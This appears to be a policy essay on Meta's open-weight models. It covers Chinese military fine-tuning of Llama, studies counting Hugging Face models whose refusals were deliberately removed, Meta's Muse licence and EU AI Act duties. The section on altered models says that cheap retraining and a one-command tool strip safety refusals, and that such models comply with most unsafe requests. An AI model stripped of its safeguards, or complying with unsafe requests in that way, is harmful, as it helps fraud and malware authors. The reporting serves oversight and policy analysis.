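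ChatBIT is a 13-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 100,000 items of military dialogue, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. The Decoder identifies the base model as the first Llama, but The Japan Times identifies it as Llama 2. The paper describing ChatBIT doesn't establish that the Chinese army ever used it.

Meta replied that its terms prohibited military use of its models. They did, but the researchers already had the weights, and the case became public only because they published a paper. A military laboratory that kept its work secret could have done the same without Meta finding out. Asked whether China could be kept out of such technology, William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters, "No, I don't see how you can", as quoted in Pakistan Today's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military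 use*.

Better safety training would probably not have helped either. Summarising intelligence reports looks much like summarising any others, so little in the request would trigger a refusal. Meta forbade the use because of who the users were, which a model can't check.

Later that month, Meta decided to let US defence agencies use Llama. Scale AI, in which Meta later bought a stake, offers a version of Llama 3 called Defense Llama for work such as planning military or intelligence operations. According to SourceForge's product listing, it is available only in controlled US government environments.

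Meta thus allowed American agencies to do roughly what it forbade the Chinese army to do. The permission mattered in practice to Scale AI, since a company can't easily sell software to a government if the underlying model's licence bans that use. There is no sign that the ban affected the Chinese researchers.

### Models with their refusals removed

Further training can remove a model's refusals cheaply, and people who do this often publish the result. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, tried to count these altered models on Hugging Face. They work at 10a Labs, and their count covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It had three steps:

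1. They searched for 55 words and phrases that people use to advertise such models, including Chinese and Japanese ones.
2. They added everything published by 15 accounts already known for this work, which brought the total to 17,727 candidates.
3. They had GPT-5 sort the candidates and discard those that didn't belong.

This left 3,471 original models with their safety training deliberately weakened or removed, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, 547 blends of several models and 178 harmful training sets. Western models made up 57 percent of the total, and Llama accounted for 52 percent of those whose origin was known, so about 30 percent of the altered models probably came from Llama.

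The copies matter because they are compressed, which lets a model run on an ordinary home computer. They also make removal much less effective. Each original has an average of 2.4 copies, mostly under other people's accounts, so deleting the original leaves the copies online. Three accounts published 52 percent of the copies. One has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but Garcia and colleagues say that copies of its models persist elsewhere. A website that wanted to reduce the supply would achieve more by dealing with a few such accounts than by pursuing more than a thousand people who alter models.

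Altering a model has also become easier. Before November 2025, it took some knowledge of how language models work inside, and people published about 89 new altered models a month. Then a free program reduced the job to one command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month.

The researchers found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended one of these models. They classified 411 of the programs, or 25 percent, as openly malicious, for example because they were built for fraud or for writing malware. The rest could serve good or bad purposes, and included many general chatbots as well as security tools.

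The counts could be too high or too low. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown. The search would have missed models whose publishers didn't advertise the change, and any on private computers or other websites. The researchers counted entries on Hugging Face, so they may have counted the same weights more than once.

#### How often people download them

Garcia and colleagues did not count downloads, but an earlier study did. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, trained a program to recognise altered models from their connections to other models. It found 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or under 2 percent. Each had an average of 15,461 downloads, which gives a total of

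11,598 × 15,461 ≈ 179 million downloads

Most altered models must have had far fewer downloads than the average. The tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million, so the top ten together had at least 26 million, or 14 percent of the total. The number of downloads may also exceed the number of users, because one user may download several versions and an automated system may fetch the same file every time it starts. The download figure shows that altered models are easy to find and heavily used, but not how many people use them or what for.

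The two studies used different methods and covered different periods, so comparing their totals would not show how fast the number of altered models is growing. In the second study, the number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

Removing refusals doesn't always work completely. Sokhansanj (2025), whose results Garcia and colleagues summarise, found that altered models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests. None of these studies measured whether the answers were good enough to help someone do harm.

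### The Muse Model License

Meta wrote a new licence for Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Meta describes the licence's commercial terms as "limited" and says many developers can use the model for free. Riley (2026) reports the main conditions in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*.

| | Llama 4 licence | Muse Model License |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a separate agreement | Companies with over 700 million monthly users when the model came out | Companies that sell the model as a hosted service and have passed $20 million in revenue over 12 months |
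| Labels | Meta's copyright notice, and "Llama" at the start of a new model's name | "Built with Muse Spark Open" on products |
| Military use | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Critical infrastructure | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The biggest change is that the new clause requires any hosting company of moderate size to negotiate with Meta, whereas the Llama clause affected a handful of giant competitors. Meta probably intends this mainly to earn money or protect its own service, but it could also help with safety if Meta made filtering and monitoring a condition of the separate agreement. It is unclear whether Meta does.

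The new licence controls people who run their own copies no better than the old one did. Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of open models, already offers a copy of Muse Spark Open and names the Muse licence on its page, so users can see which terms apply. But even when a publisher cooperates like this, nobody checks whether users follow the terms.

*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, expects developers in China to use the model and welcomes this. Meta cannot reliably tell whether a download comes from a Chinese software company or a military laboratory.

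Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence contains no list of forbidden uses, so a military laboratory could use the model without breaking Meta's terms. Meta gave up a legal claim against misuse, but it seems unlikely that the company would have used one often.

### The EU's AI Act

European law puts most of its duties on a model's provider, normally the company that first offers it in the EU. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to:

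- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the material used in training

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Constantin and Kitson both point out that the exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The provider of such a model has all four duties, whatever the licence, and must also test the model with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. Incident reporting is difficult to do well for open weights, because Meta can report only the incidents it hears about.

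The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the level at which Meta's own framework automatically applies. A common rule of thumb gives an idea of whether Muse Spark Open would reach it:

calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

Only 42 billion of the model's 816 billion parameters are active for each token, so its training would reach the limit at about 40 trillion tokens (10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 42 billion)). That is nearly 30 times as much text as Meta used to train the first Llama, but quite plausible for a large model in 2026.

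Kitson's article presents the release as a way to benefit from the open-source exemption. Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify, even if its training stayed below the limit. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines don't count a licence as open source if some commercial users must get a separate one. Muse Glimmer's licence should qualify.

Meta has published the required training summary for its hosted model, Muse Spark. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, assessed the summary in July 2026. On its criteria for the document itself, AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the summary about 72 out of 100 for transparency and 48 for usefulness. Meta has refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, but the Act applies to it anyway, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

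A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company then has a provider's duties for the part it changed, such as documenting the new training data. A company that stays under the threshold has no duties as a model provider, though it may have others for the application it builds.

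Under the rule, a bank that fine-tunes Llama to write customer letters doesn't have to document a model it didn't make. Neither do people who remove the model's refusals, since that can take only a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training. Criminal law still applies to what they do with the model, but the police have to identify them to enforce it.
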